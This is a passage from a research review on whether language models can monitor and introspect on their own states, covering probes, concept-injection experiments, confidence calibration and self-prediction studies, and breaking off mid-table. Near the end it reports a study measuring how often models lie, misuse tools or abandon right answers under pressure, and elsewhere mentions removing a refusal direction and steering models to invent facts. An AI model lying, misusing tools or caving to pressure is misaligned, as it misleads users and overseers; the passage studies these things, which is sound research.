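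Zhang concludes that models can work around their limits by writing out steps or using a calculator, but that knowing when to do so requires an awareness of those limits that current architectures lack. The examples do not establish this. If the number of digits is a good enough clue, a model can decide to use a calculator without any insight into its own processing. Claude also compared 9.11 with 9.9 correctly in another context, so it had the ability to catch its mistake but did not use it. A different prompt or more training might correct this failure of control. Zhang's analysis also leaves out models that use tools or write extended reasoning, as most current systems do.

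### Detecting and correcting a wrong step

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured whether a model can detect its own mistakes, which the experiments above did not. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial word problems. A program generated the problems and their solutions, which compute one quantity at a time. All arithmetic used remainders after division by 23 to keep each calculation easy. They trained one set of models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23.

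The most common mistake was to start on a quantity before computing the others it depends on. Ye and colleagues looked for a signal of this mistake with a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. Just after the model named the next quantity, the probe used the last layer's activations to predict whether that quantity was ready to compute. An earlier paper in the series, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2024), introduced the method and proposed a way to predict some errors before the model started its solution.

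The probe was right about 99% of the time across all the quantities in a problem, but it detected only about 60% of the model's mistakes. Most quantities are easy to judge, but the mistakes are cases the model has already misjudged. For example, if 10 of a model's 1,000 steps are wrong, a probe that detects 6 of them and also flags 1% of the correct steps is right on more than 98% of all steps, yet about 10 of its 16 flags are false.

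Fixed depth probably does not explain the missed errors. To tell whether a quantity can be computed yet, a network mainly has to look up which values that quantity depends on and check whether they have appeared.

Ye and colleagues then had a program delete the model's last sentence whenever the probe detected an error and let the model try again, up to ten times per solution. On the hardest problems in this set, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector raised it much more, so the errors the probe missed limited the gain.

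Training on corrected mistakes worked far better. The researchers inserted quantities that could not yet be calculated into the training solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back". When every step of those solutions had a 50% chance of a mistake, accuracy on the same problems rose from 78% to about 95%. Because the mistakes made each solution longer, the models saw fewer problems than before in the same amount of training text.

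It is not clear how much of this gain came from correcting mistakes. Models trained with a 20% chance of a mistake went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on hard problems. This could still account for much of their improvement, since the original models failed on only about a fifth of the hardest problems. But the inserted mistakes may also have taught the models which quantities to avoid in the first place.

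Detecting errors was much easier to learn than correcting them. The probe could detect errors after only a tiny adjustment to a model that had never seen a mistake in training. The same kind of model did not learn to correct itself through LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. It did learn when Ye and colleagues updated all its weights on many corrected mistakes, but this took at least as much training as including such data from the start. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the original models had some monitoring but did not use it for control.

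### Carrying hidden states from token to token

Another approach changes the architecture. In the State Stream Transformer, each layer mixes a small part of its own output for the previous token into its computation for the current one. Hidden results can then build up within a layer without passing through the written text. The model can also run several passes before it writes each token.

Aviss (2025), in *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, added this mechanism to the open model Llama 3.1 8B without retraining it, and reported "emergent metacognitive behaviours". The main evidence is a few transcripts. A prompt described the model as "highly experimental" and invited it to work out the truth about itself. The modified model began to repeat words, and in one response it wrote that it was getting confused.

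The prompt asked for introspection, and the model could read the repeated words in the text, so it could have commented on them without any access to its internal state. As a control, Aviss inserted repeated words into the ordinary model's output, and that model made no such remarks. But the repetitions were different, and Aviss acknowledges that another pattern might have produced the remarks. A better test would give the ordinary model the exact text that preceded the remark and see how it continued.

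The benchmark results do not support the claim either. Aviss reports that the modified model scored 89.0% on GSM8K, which tests grade-school mathematics, compared with an official score of 84.5% for the original model. But the modified model had a second attempt, with more passes per token, at every question it got wrong. On its first attempt it scored 83.0%, missing 224 of 1,319 questions. On ARC Challenge, which tests science knowledge, it scored 86.3% on its first attempt, compared with 86.9% for the original model under the same prompt. Choosing which answers to retry is a form of metacognitive control, but the experimenter made that choice, using the correct answers.

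*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) provides a better comparison with a trained version. It added the mechanism to Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model, and gave the modified model and an ordinary copy the same fine-tuning. Both answered the 198 difficult four-choice science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary copy | 46.0% |
| One pass per token | 51.0% or 55.1% |
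| Two passes per token | 47.0% |
| Three passes per token | 47.5% |
| Four passes per token | 42.9% |
| One to four passes, stopping once the answer is right | 61.1% |

The last figure again depends on someone who knows the correct answers. A person who guessed at random up to four times, stopping when right, would score 68% on such a test. The model's attempts are not independent guesses, but it is still unfair to compare its score over several attempts with the ordinary copy's score on one.

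With one pass per token, the new model answered 10 more questions correctly than the ordinary copy in one run and 18 more in another. The two runs differed only in how the software grouped the questions into batches, so part of the gain may be noise. Extra passes lowered accuracy. With four passes, the model got 36 of the 109 questions it had answered correctly with one pass wrong, and corrected 12 of the 89 it had missed.

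The model has no built-in signal for when to stop, so Aviss trained a small probe to predict when another pass per token would make a right answer wrong. The probe reads the activations at the first token of the response. Using it to choose the number of passes gave a score of 59.1%, but this was on the same questions used to train it. On questions left out of its training, the probe detected 29 of the 48 right answers that another pass would make wrong, or 60%, compared with an expected 37% for a probe with no relevant information. The activations therefore contain some information about which answers another pass would make wrong, but the model needs the separate probe to use it.

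## Measurements of self-knowledge inside the network

Researchers also use probes like Aviss's to study ordinary language models. With an open model, they can record every activation and look for information about whether the model can answer a question correctly or has made a mistake, even when its reply doesn't show this. Finding such information is easier than showing that the model uses it.

### What a linear probe can and cannot show

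The simplest probe is linear. It takes a vector h of activations, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b).

The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on labelled examples, such as answers known to be right or wrong. If the probe also works on new examples, right and wrong answers must tend to lie in different places along the direction w.

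Even so, later parts of the network may not use that direction. Similarly, a nurse can measure a patient's blood pressure with a cuff, but the patient usually can't feel it. To find out whether the network uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

A probe can also predict errors just by detecting hard problems, without evaluating any answer.

### Probes that predict whether an answer is right

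Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try again, so one chain of thought can contain several answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed six open reasoning models. They split each chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had another model mark the answer in each piece as right or wrong, and recorded the last layer's activations at the end of the piece. They then trained a small network to predict the mark from those activations, though in many cases a linear probe was enough.

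AUC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between the probe's scores and the share of answers that are right. These results are for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
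| MATH (competition problems) | MATH | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| MATH | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| MATH | AIME (harder competition problems) | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| MATH | KnowLogic (logic puzzles) | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | KnowLogic | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The probe trained on MATH still separated right from wrong answers fairly well on AIME, but its scores were badly calibrated there. A likely reason is that about 77% of the model's intermediate answers were right on MATH, but only 35% were on AIME. The best result, an AUC above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, comes from just 104 answers to 25 problems.

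A probe could also make predictions before the model reached an answer. Its accuracy on MATH was about 65% a tenth of the way through an attempt and 79% at the end. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a probe that always predicted "right" would score about 77%. The early signal suggests that the probe partly detects how hard the problem is, because at that point there is no answer to check. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of correctness.

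Zhang, Chen and colleagues then used the probe to stop the model once an answer scored above 0.85. This cut the number of tokens by about 24%, while accuracy barely changed, from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 cut tokens by 19% with no change in accuracy. They conclude that the model has information about correctness that it doesn't use. But a measure of difficulty could produce similar savings by stopping early on easy problems. The model was also trained to imitate reasoning chains written by DeepSeek-R1, so it may have copied that model's tendency to double-check.

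These activations come from forward passes that have access to the written work, which should in theory make checking easier. A probe did much worse on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary model that writes only short solutions.

### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal inside language models that tracks whether a model has facts about a name, and then altered that signal. They asked the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

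They searched the activations with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Across all four categories, some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The leading "known" direction was active on the song title "Yellow Submarine", and the leading "unknown" direction was active on the invented title "Turquoise Submarine". The clearest directions appeared in the middle layers.

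The experimenters then changed these signals in the chat version of the 2B model. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about names it did not know, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" direction led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

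The model therefore uses this signal. The "unknown" direction works partly by reducing how much later layers attend to the name, including some layers that normally retrieve facts about it. But the signal had much less influence on the model's reports about its knowledge. When asked directly whether it was sure it knew a name, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the signal shifted this preference only slightly.

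Ferrando and colleagues also looked at questions that a chat model answered instead of refusing. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model, they used a single direction, read just before the answer began, to separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73. The same direction was active on news reports about undisclosed or unexplained events, so it seems to represent missing information in general.

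### Neurofeedback

In neurofeedback, people watch a live measurement of their own brain activity and learn to change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to open models in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

1. They collected 1,200 short descriptions of moral or immoral behaviour, and used half to choose directions in the activations and half for the tests.
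2. One direction came from a linear probe for morality. The others were principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ranked by how much the activations vary along them.
3. For each sentence, they averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens and calculated the position of this average along the chosen direction. The sentence got the label 1 if its position was above the median and 0 if it was below.
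4. They showed the model up to 256 sentences with their labels. The prompt described the label as a score of the activation of the model's "brain", but did not specify the direction.
5. In the reporting task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. In the control task, it had to shift its activations towards a given label, either by writing a sentence of its own or while processing one supplied by the experimenters.

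Reporting improved with more examples. Llama 3.1 8B did best on the morality direction, and it did better on the first principal components than on later ones. It did much worse than a linear classifier with direct access to the activations, so the activations contained much more information than the model could report.

Control followed a similar pattern. The models shifted their activations much more when they wrote their own sentences than when the sentence was fixed. With a fixed sentence, the effect was close to zero in the early layers.

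Li, Xiong and colleagues estimated how many directions a model can control by comparing the shift along the target direction with the average shift along all the directions they measured. The shift along the target direction was larger than average for components up to the 32nd, but smaller for the 128th and 512th. They infer that the controllable space has between 32 and 128 dimensions, while the activation vectors of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries. The estimate is rough because they tested only seven components and chose the cut-off themselves. It also covers only the directions a model can control, not those it can report on. They conclude that the reportable space is much smaller than the full activation space, but give no figure for it. Control was also imprecise, since prompts aimed at other directions usually shifted an early component more than prompts aimed at that component did.

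### Could the model just be reading the sentence?

A model given many moral sentences labelled 1 and immoral ones labelled 0 can learn the rule from the text, without access to its own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this explanation in two ways.

First, they shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the probe, which produced a direction with no obvious meaning. A sentence's position along that direction still determined its label, so a model with access to the position could have predicted the label perfectly, but accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. Second, they trained probes to predict the principal-component labels from the vectors that enter the first layer, before the network has done any processing. These probes did at least as well as the models.

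Singh and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested whether models can report which of two conflicting "beliefs" dominates, such as their stored knowledge that Paris is the capital of France and a claim in the prompt that it is Rome. Gemma 3 27B sorted conflicts involving the stored belief into the correct one of three categories 48% of the time. A probe given only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time.

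These results remove the main reason for believing that the models were monitoring themselves, but they do not prove that the models ignored their activations. A model might have access to some directions but not to an arbitrary one, and a successful probe on the input shows only that the input was sufficient. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt.

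The problem affects any test on an unaltered network. The text and the weights together determine every activation, so an outsider with both could in principle work out anything in the model's reports about its internal state. A stronger test changes the activations while keeping the text the same.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this test on several of Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector v for a concept such as bread, he recorded the activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added a multiple of the vector to the activations at one layer,

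h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model and would do so in half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about.

A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases in which a model first writes about the concept, such as bread, and then infers the injection from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

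Success peaked sharply at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and also depended on the strength of the injection. The model usually missed weak injections, while strong ones made it talk about the concept without recognising an injection, or produce garbled text. In one failure, where the injected concept was the ocean, the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

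Injections in later layers sometimes produced a delayed report. In one trial the model denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. The delay fits the upward flow of information in a transformer, since the lower layers can't process the altered word until the next pass.

Opus 4.1 rarely succeeded without an explanation of the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered "yes" in 42% of trials with an injection, compared with 20% without one. It showed any sign of having recognised the injected concept in only 2 of the 50 replies.

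In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into its activations before that word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to compare what it said with stored activations from earlier in the conversation. Injection worked best just over halfway through the network, so this ability probably uses a different mechanism from reporting injections.

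### Replications in open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied the smaller Gemma 3 27B before and after the removal of a direction that promotes refusals.

| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms without an injection |
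|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not given separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, at the best layer for each ability | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, at the best layer for each ability | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with the refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The figures for Gemma 3 27B were measured with a weaker injection than the one that worked best. The increase after removing the refusal direction suggests that the model often contains a signal of the injection but does not report it. Its training may have taught it to deny having thoughts.

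Detecting an injection and naming its concept appear to be separate abilities. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, 75% of its guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald found that wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Stopping the injection just before the model replied hardly affected detection, but when the injection was in the middle or later layers, the model mentioned the concept much less often. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones. The model may detect only that something is unusual and then guess the concept, naming the right one only if the continuing injection pushes it to write that word.

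An injection can also make a model say "yes" to other questions, so zero false alarms are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. Lindsey found no such bias in Opus 4.1 on unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original prompt, and at many layers the models were as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that they had received one themselves. Even at one of the better layers for Qwen, an injection made it claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported an injection into itself more often than it made either claim, so the bias explains only part of the result.

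*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives evidence against a simple bias towards "yes". For 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, Gemma reported an injection both when the experimenters added the difference between the two concepts' vectors and when they subtracted it. A vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection if detection depended on a single direction.

The paper traces detection to a two-stage circuit. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to unusual activations and suppress "gate" features in later layers, which otherwise make the model answer "no". Before post-training, the model did not have this circuit and reported injections about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, became able to distinguish injections from their absence when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies.

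### An anomaly in the activations or in the text?

Singh and colleagues tested whether models specifically detect changes to their activations or react to anything strange. They added trials in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials.

In that test, the models could only choose between "injection" and "nothing", and the prompt did push them towards the concept, so the result is not decisive on its own. The next test also let them report a manipulation of the text. Llama then performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen tended to choose "nothing". Singh and colleagues conclude that the original results could come from a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

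This result weakens the claim that a model knows what has happened to it, but not the claim that it has detected something, since a model can detect an injection even if it also responds to other disturbances. In the original experiment, the text was the same with and without an injection, so any difference in the reports had to come from the altered activations. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access to inner states mixed, a judgment that also covers tests of how well models predict their own outputs.

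### Does it count as introspection?

Part of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish define it as a process by which a system represents its current mental states in a form it can use to control its behaviour. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan count a model's self-report as introspective if the report is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. These "lightweight" definitions do not require consciousness. A successful report of an injected concept plausibly meets the second definition.

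Lindsey also requires that the state's influence on the model's report stay inside the model, rather than pass through its written words, and that the model represent the fact that it is in the state. If an injection of "love" makes a model complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", the injection may only have made that word more likely. Answering whether it detects an injection requires a further step from the model, but Lindsey acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence of such a representation. He also doubts that recognising unknown names is introspection, because in one Claude model the mechanism that recognises a name seemed to work separately from those that retrieve facts about its bearer. If so, the model judges whether a name is familiar without examining what it can recall.

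Singh and colleagues argue that even perfect detection would not establish introspection in the strong sense. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector was unusually long. Its report would be accurate and caused by the altered state, but the program would have no representation of its own states as such. Singh and colleagues would want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's other representations. The two-stage circuit is a first step toward that evidence, though it could also be a more elaborate version of the same program.

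Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, rejects the lightweight definitions for three other reasons.

- Introspection needs a subject that persists while it examines its own states. Language models only create the appearance of one, since each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre.
- People who introspect cannot be wrong about whose state they are reporting. A model can be, because it relies on public text that could equally support a judgment about another system.
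- Many systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting, so the lightweight definitions include far too much.

The second objection is weaker for injections, which do not appear in any text. But at some layers Qwen was just as likely to report an injection into another model, which unexpectedly supports the objection. The first objection depends on how much continuity a subject needs. Stored activations connect the steps of a conversation, but this falls far short of the psychological continuity Zakharova has in mind.

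Lederman and Mahowald defend the word "introspection" by comparing models with people. In an influential 1977 account, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour. A model that correctly detects a disturbance and then guesses "apple" may be doing something similar. If introspection had to identify content reliably, much of what people call introspection would not qualify either.

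Neither side's argument depends on fixed depth. Zakharova's objections would apply equally to a network with unlimited layers, and a very shallow network can satisfy a lightweight definition.

### Why the theorems allow these results

Recognising a name mainly requires a lookup, and detecting an injection requires a comparison with what is normal in the context. Neither task needs more sequential steps as the input grows. The evidence for both contradicts the broad claim in *S-AI-Recursive* that a feed-forward network has no mechanism for detecting internal inconsistencies. The evidence is consistent with the limit on monitoring long lists of five-card shuffles, because none of these experiments tested whether one pass could check such a long sequence of dependent steps.

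That limit also applies to linear probes, because adding a weighted sum to a fixed-depth network still gives a shallow circuit. Suppose a probe judges one-pass answers to random lists of even permutations, with every list the same length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the probe's AUC should fall towards 0.5 as the lists get longer. The AUC could in principle reach 1 if there were a written chain of steps to check.

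## Behavioural tests of confidence and self-knowledge

Probes and injections need access to a model's activations, which the developers of most commercial models do not share. Behavioural tests need only the model's outputs. The simplest test, asking a model how sure it is, gives weak evidence because models learn from human writing that includes descriptions of doubt and self-examination. They can therefore write a convincing account of an inner state without basing it on one.

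Animals cannot say how confident they are, so psychologists let them skip trials and check whether they skip the ones they are likely to fail. Ackerman (2025) adapted this approach in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* to test 17 language models released between February 2024 and August 2025.

### Games that reward self-knowledge

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model answers each question itself or delegates it to a simulated teammate, aiming to maximise the team's number of correct answers. The model first sees how the teammate did on 50 other questions, and never has to state how confident it is. The model and the teammate might each get half the questions right on their own. If the model delegated exactly the questions it would get wrong, and the teammate got half of those right, the team would score 75%.

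The game used 447 difficult science questions and 500 factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Every model had already answered them in a separate test, which identified the questions that were hard for it.

A model could also do well by using surface signs that a question is hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for surface features when measuring how well the earlier results predicted delegation. These features included the question's subject, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, its difficulty according to human raters. For some models, the controls also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

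After controlling for surface features, the correlation between being right and choosing to answer never exceeded 0.3, so correctness explained at most 9% of the remaining variation. Few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions, although newer models tended to do better. Replacing correctness with a more sensitive measure, the spread of the model's probabilities over the multiple-choice options in the earlier test, raised the correlation to nearly 0.5 for the best model. Models therefore seem to act on an internal signal of uncertainty, although that signal is a mediocre guide to whether they are right.

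Surface features often predicted delegation at least as well, and the models used them badly. For example, several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models nearly always answered too often. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

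The effect also appeared when the model's entire reply was one token, meaning "answer" or "delegate". A model that does not reason before replying produces that token in a single forward pass. Within one pass, then, a model can apparently monitor its own uncertainty and use the result to control its behaviour, though only weakly. Ackerman acknowledges that the controls may have missed some surface cues, and that developers may have taught some models which kinds of question they are bad at.

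Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman repeats a question from the earlier test, tells the model that its answer was wrong without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out what it would have answered. Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so Ackerman compares the results with a neutral version, in which the model is told only that its first response was lost.

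A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game gains 40 points out of a possible 80, for a score of 0.5, which is about the highest any model achieved. A model that picked at random from four options would change 75% of its answers, more than any of these models did. But on questions they had originally got wrong, nearly all the models chose the right answer more often than chance, and most of those that changed an answer usually switched to their original second choice, so they were not simply guessing. Some models also became more erratic in the game, which could account for part of their score. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed an effect on both multiple-choice sets that none of these alternatives could explain.

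Different models did best in this game and at delegating, so predicting an answer and judging whether it will be right seem to be separate skills.

### Confidence with and without written reasoning

If written reasoning lifts the limit on a single pass, it should also make a model's confidence more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same networks, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions and harder multiple-choice questions, then placed their confidence in one of ten bands.

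Calibration improved consistently. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the calibration error of a Qwen model fell from 0.13 to 0.04 in its reasoning version, and that of a GLM model fell from 0.08 to 0.03, although accuracy hardly changed. Discrimination improved less evenly. The AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.78 for GLM but only from 0.77 to 0.78 for Qwen. Overall, the reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The paper's tables list identical scores for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, so six of these comparisons may reflect a copying error.)

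All three exceptions were in discrimination on the harder questions, and two were in mathematics, where extra steps ought to help most. Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the multiple-choice format. The ordinary models usually reported 95% confidence, but dropped to 85% when their answer was not an option and they had to choose the nearest one. Yoon and colleagues consider this an unearned advantage, but a missing answer is good evidence of a mistake, and using it is a sensible form of monitoring. Reasoning models may also correct the errors they notice before they answer, which would leave the errors that are hardest to detect.

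These comparisons do not isolate the effect of writing, because the ordinary models also wrote out short solutions. Yoon and colleagues isolated it in a further experiment by removing different parts of the finished chains of one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asking the model again for its answer and confidence. These are the results on TriviaQA.

| What the model could read | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
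|---|---|---|---|
| The whole chain | 73% | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| The chain without its discussion of confidence | 72% | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| The chain without hedges such as "maybe" | 73% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| The chain without dead ends and second thoughts | 73% | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| No chain | 70% | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Without a chain of thought, the model was almost as accurate but much worse at judging its answers. The abandoned approaches and second thoughts in the chain mattered most, while explicit discussion of confidence made little difference. Removing the hedges made the model overconfident, but its confidence ratings became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Almost all of those ratings were then either 95% or 65%, and the answers rated 95% were mostly right while those rated 65% were mostly wrong.

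Written reasoning therefore helps a model monitor its answers, in this case probably by supplying more evidence, such as a related fact that fits the answer or a rival candidate that is hard to rule out. Sequential depth is an unlikely explanation because recalling a fact takes few steps and writing out the reasoning barely improved accuracy. Ordinary models also benefited when the prompt included three examples of this exploratory style, which raised GLM's AUC on TriviaQA from 0.63 to 0.80. Forcing reasoning models to reason for longer did not reliably help.

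### Medical questions with no right option

Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, tested twelve models on multiple-choice medical questions. Some questions lacked a correct option, and others could not be answered from the information given. The models did well on ordinary questions but gave confident answers even when no option was right.

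To notice that a multiple-choice question is missing the right option, a model has to work out the answer and then reject every option. Exam questions almost always include the right answer, so a model trained on them may learn to pick the closest option. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" would reinforce this habit.

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) retested the benchmark's 1,373 questions on GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.5, and disputes the general conclusion that models lack metacognition. A model might distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones well but fail to notice missing options, or the reverse.

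Other medical studies measured stated confidence directly. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* found that GPT-4o was underconfident, with 74% of its answers correct and an average confidence of 63%, while GPT-3.5 was badly overconfident, with 49% correct and an average confidence of 82%. Neither model's confidence differed much between right and wrong answers. GPT-4o averaged 64% when right and 59% when wrong, and GPT-3.5 was slightly more confident when wrong. These averages alone don't show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because even a small gap can separate them if it is consistent.

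*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the confidence models stated with the probabilities they computed. On 2,487 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the models typically stated 90% to 100% confidence, whether or not they were right. The probability of the chosen option was more informative. It was above 80% significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones, and when a model was wrong, it had often spread its probability over several options. The models had therefore computed information about correctness that their stated confidence did not reflect.

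*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared the calibration of models and people across five domains, and found the models better calibrated in 13 of 24 comparisons, equal in four and worse in seven.

### Whether a model can predict itself better than an outsider can

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as whether a reply would be an even number or what its second letter would be. The models had to answer without a chain of thought. GPT-4o got 33% of these questions right at first and 49% after fine-tuning on examples of its own behaviour.

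A model's correct prediction of its own behaviour does not prove self-knowledge, because anyone familiar with language models might make the same prediction. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with only 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage did not depend on which model was more capable.

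Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict their own behaviour by simulating their replies. If a model is asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", its earlier layers might settle on "Fuji" and later ones pick out the "u", all in one forward pass. Writing a film review takes hundreds of passes, and models predicted the tone of their own reviews no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Fixed depth would explain this, because one pass cannot simulate hundreds in sequence. However, models also predicted themselves no better than another model did in some short tasks. Llama was 74.5% accurate in predicting whether it would give in to pressure such as "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate in predicting whether Llama would.

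The comparison with an outsider is the right kind of control because it distinguishes self-knowledge from general knowledge. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that recorded their temperature while they slept, and correctly reports a fever. The report is accurate and the fever caused it, so it meets Comsa and Shanahan's lightweight definition of introspection. But anyone else could have read the thermometer. For a model's report to count as introspection, the paper requires it to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without that advantage, users gain nothing by asking the model instead of an external evaluator.

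Their own experiment is less convincing than the definition. They asked models to judge their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token. The models did no better than chance, and judged themselves no more accurately than they judged one another. They nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. But the program applies the temperature after the network has finished its computation, so the network never receives the setting. A model's only evidence is the text, which an outsider can also read.

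The control in *Looking Inward* is also incomplete. The two models differ in many ways besides whether they are predicting themselves, and similar models tend to give similar answers. A model that always gave its own most likely answer would predict itself best, near copies slightly less well and unrelated models worst, even if it could not examine itself.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models predict themselves better than they predict similar models. They used 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They showed each model pairs of sentences that differed in grammar and recorded which sentence it gave the higher probability. They also asked each model which sentence was better, and measured how well one model's stated preferences matched another's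 probabilities. The match was better for similar models, but a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. The same was true when the models chose between possible next words, even in nonsense text where there was no right answer. None of these models had been trained to predict themselves, so the result does not rule out that fine-tuning could produce this ability.

Lindsey thinks models predict their own behaviour better than that of other models because each has access to the concepts it has learned, but he does not think this shows that they are aware of their own processing.

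*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. It measured how often each model showed behaviours such as abandoning a right answer under pressure, misusing a tool or lying, then compared several ways of predicting which situations would produce each behaviour most often.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
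|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
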